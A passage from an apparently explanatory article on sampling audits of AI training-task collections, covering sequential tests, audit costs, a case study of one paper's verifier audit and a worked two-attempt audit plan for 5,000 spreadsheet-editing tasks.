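An auditor who wants the option to continue can use a sequential test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The auditor keeps a running score that starts at 1 and compares two flaw rates, here 0.1% and 1%. Each sound task multiplies the score by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each flawed task multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or one tenth. The auditor accepts the collection when the score reaches 20, which is 1/α.

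If the true flaw rate is 1%, the expected value of the multiplier is exactly 1:

0.99 × (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 × (0.001/0.01) = 1

At higher flaw rates the score falls on average with each inspection. Whenever the score doesn't rise on average, the chance that it ever grows twentyfold is at most one in twenty, however long the auditor continues. The auditor accepts the collection after 332 tasks if none is flawed, 587 if one is and 842 if two are. A very large collection with a true flaw rate of 0.1% always passes eventually, after about 445 inspections on average. With a bad collection the test could go on forever, so the auditor needs a limit on inspections. Stopping at any point and rejecting the collection adds no risk of a false acceptance.

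### Auditing many collections at once

Testing many collections increases the chance of a false acceptance, just as testing one collection repeatedly does. If a developer audits 20 suppliers' collections with the 299-task plan and all have a flaw rate of 1%, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. To keep the chance of any false acceptance to 5%, the developer has to divide α by 20, which requires 597 clean tasks from each supplier.

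Whether that is necessary depends on the claim. A developer who buys from every supplier that passes, and can tolerate an occasional bad purchase, may accept a 5% chance that any given bad collection passes. But if 90 of 100 collections have a flaw rate of 1% and the other ten have a rate of 0.1%, about four or five of the 90 will pass on average, along with about seven of the ten. Nearly two in five of the accepted collections will then be bad.

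Industrial standards treat a series of batches differently from a single batch. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) is meant for a continuing series from one producer and one process. Its protection depends on rules that tighten inspection or end sampling when quality gets worse, and a developer who buys one collection can't rely on those rules. ISO (2020) covers isolated batches and batches that a supplier resubmits after inspection, with a consumer's risk usually below 10%.

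### What an audit costs

Zhang, Xu and colleagues reported a cost of $1.30 per task for inspection by language models. At that price, the plans with 299, 473 and 628 tasks cost about $390, $610 and $820, so an auditor can easily afford a plan that allows one or two flaws. Human inspection of complicated tasks is much more expensive.

*QUEST* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of open models trained to research questions on the web. In its objective tasks, a generated program scores an answer by checking it against a tree of requirements. Ten annotators audited 100 of these tasks, drawn at random. A task could have more than 100 requirements and over 2,000 lines of checking code, and one that large took more than an hour to inspect.

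Of the 100 checking programs examined, 97 matched their tasks. One of the other three had an answer written into a requirement, and two imposed conditions that were not in the requirements. A fourth problem was a question that left out a condition the program checked, so a correct answer to the question as written could lose marks. Three flaws in 100 tasks give an upper bound of 7.6% on the flaw rate, and four give 8.9%. At a true rate of 3%, a sample of 299 tasks would contain no flaws in about one audit in 10,000.

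The audit also does not cover the tasks used for reinforcement learning. The annotators drew their sample from the set used for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate successful attempts. A task entered that set only if a teacher model had earned full marks on it. The 864 objective tasks for reinforcement learning were the ones on which the teacher never succeeded. Some are surely just hard, but others may have verifiers that reject correct work, as many of the never-solved tasks in SWE-Gym do. A check of 50 QUEST tasks before this filtering found six programs with errors in their requirements and two that did not run. Xie and colleagues attribute the better result in the later audit to the filtering.

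They also compared 110 of the programs' judgments with human ones and found two disagreements. In both, the program had accepted a wrong answer. This comparison measures errors per judgment, so it does not bound the share of flawed tasks.

At one hour per task, a zero-failure audit to bound the flaw rate at 1% takes about 300 hours, or 30 hours for each of ten inspectors. Allowing one flaw adds 174 hours. Inspecting all of a 5,000-task collection would take 5,000 hours, so sampling takes far less time even if the plan includes a second attempt.

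### A worked plan for 5,000 tasks

Suppose a team has 5,000 tasks in which a model edits spreadsheets and documents. The team wants to show at 95% confidence that fewer than 50 tasks (1%) are flawed. If inspection caught every flaw and the team made only one attempt, 290 clean tasks would be enough. The team needs a larger sample because it wants to allow for missed flaws and for one failure.

The team first defines a flaw. A task is flawed if an inspector can produce either a correct solution that the verifier rejects or a wrong one that it accepts, and a second inspector agrees with the first's reading of the instruction. The team counts unstated file names, formats and wording as flaws if the verifier requires them. A spelling mistake in the instruction counts only if it changes what the task requires.

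Next, a language model inspects every task, which costs about $6,500, and the team repairs the flaws it finds. Without this step, the audit would almost certainly fail. The team then freezes the collection as version 1.0. Because training will use all tasks equally often, every task gets the same chance of being selected for the audit. The team also records the random seed.

The plan allows two attempts, each with a 2.5% risk of a false claim. Of this, 2 percentage points are for the sample and half a point is for the estimate of the detection probability s. In each attempt, inspectors check 500 sampled tasks mixed with 50 planted ones, which have real flaws from the team's earlier collections. If 50 of the 5,000 tasks were flawed, the chance of finding none of them would be at most

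(1 − s × 500/5,000)^50

This is below 2% if s is at least 75.3%. To show that s is at least that high, with a 0.5% risk of being wrong, the inspectors have to find at least 46 of the 50 planted flaws. Inspectors who notice 95% of flaws will manage this about nine times in ten.

The team also calculates how often a good collection would pass. If only five tasks are flawed and inspectors notice 95% of flaws, the sample will appear clean 61% of the time. A collection much better than required could still well fail, so the team reserves a second attempt.

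In the first attempt, the 180th sampled task requires a sheet name that the instruction never mentions. An inspector confirms the flaw by running a correct solution, which the verifier rejects. The collection has failed the audit, so the team stops inspecting after about 200 hours, including time spent on planted tasks. It traces the sheet name to a template shared by 40 tasks, then searches the other verifiers for the same kind of comparison and finds 12 more affected tasks. The team repairs all 52 and freezes version 1.1.

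For the second attempt, the team draws a fresh sample of 500 from all 5,000 tasks and uses 50 new planted flaws, because the inspectors have seen some of the old ones. They find 49 of the 50 and no flaws in the sample. The lower bound on s is 86.1%, and the largest number of flawed tasks that the sample does not rule out is 43. The second attempt takes about 550 hours, which brings the total to about 750, not counting repairs. The team reports:

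> Version 1.0 failed its audit when inspectors confirmed a flaw in the 180th sampled task. We repaired 52 tasks with flaws from the same cause. Inspectors then examined 500 tasks drawn at random without replacement from the 5,000 in version 1.1 and found no flaws as defined in the audit protocol. They found 49 of 50 planted flaws. If they notice real flaws at least as often as planted ones, at most 43 tasks (0.86%) are flawed, at 95% confidence after allowing for both planned audits. We attach the protocol, random seeds and results of both audits.
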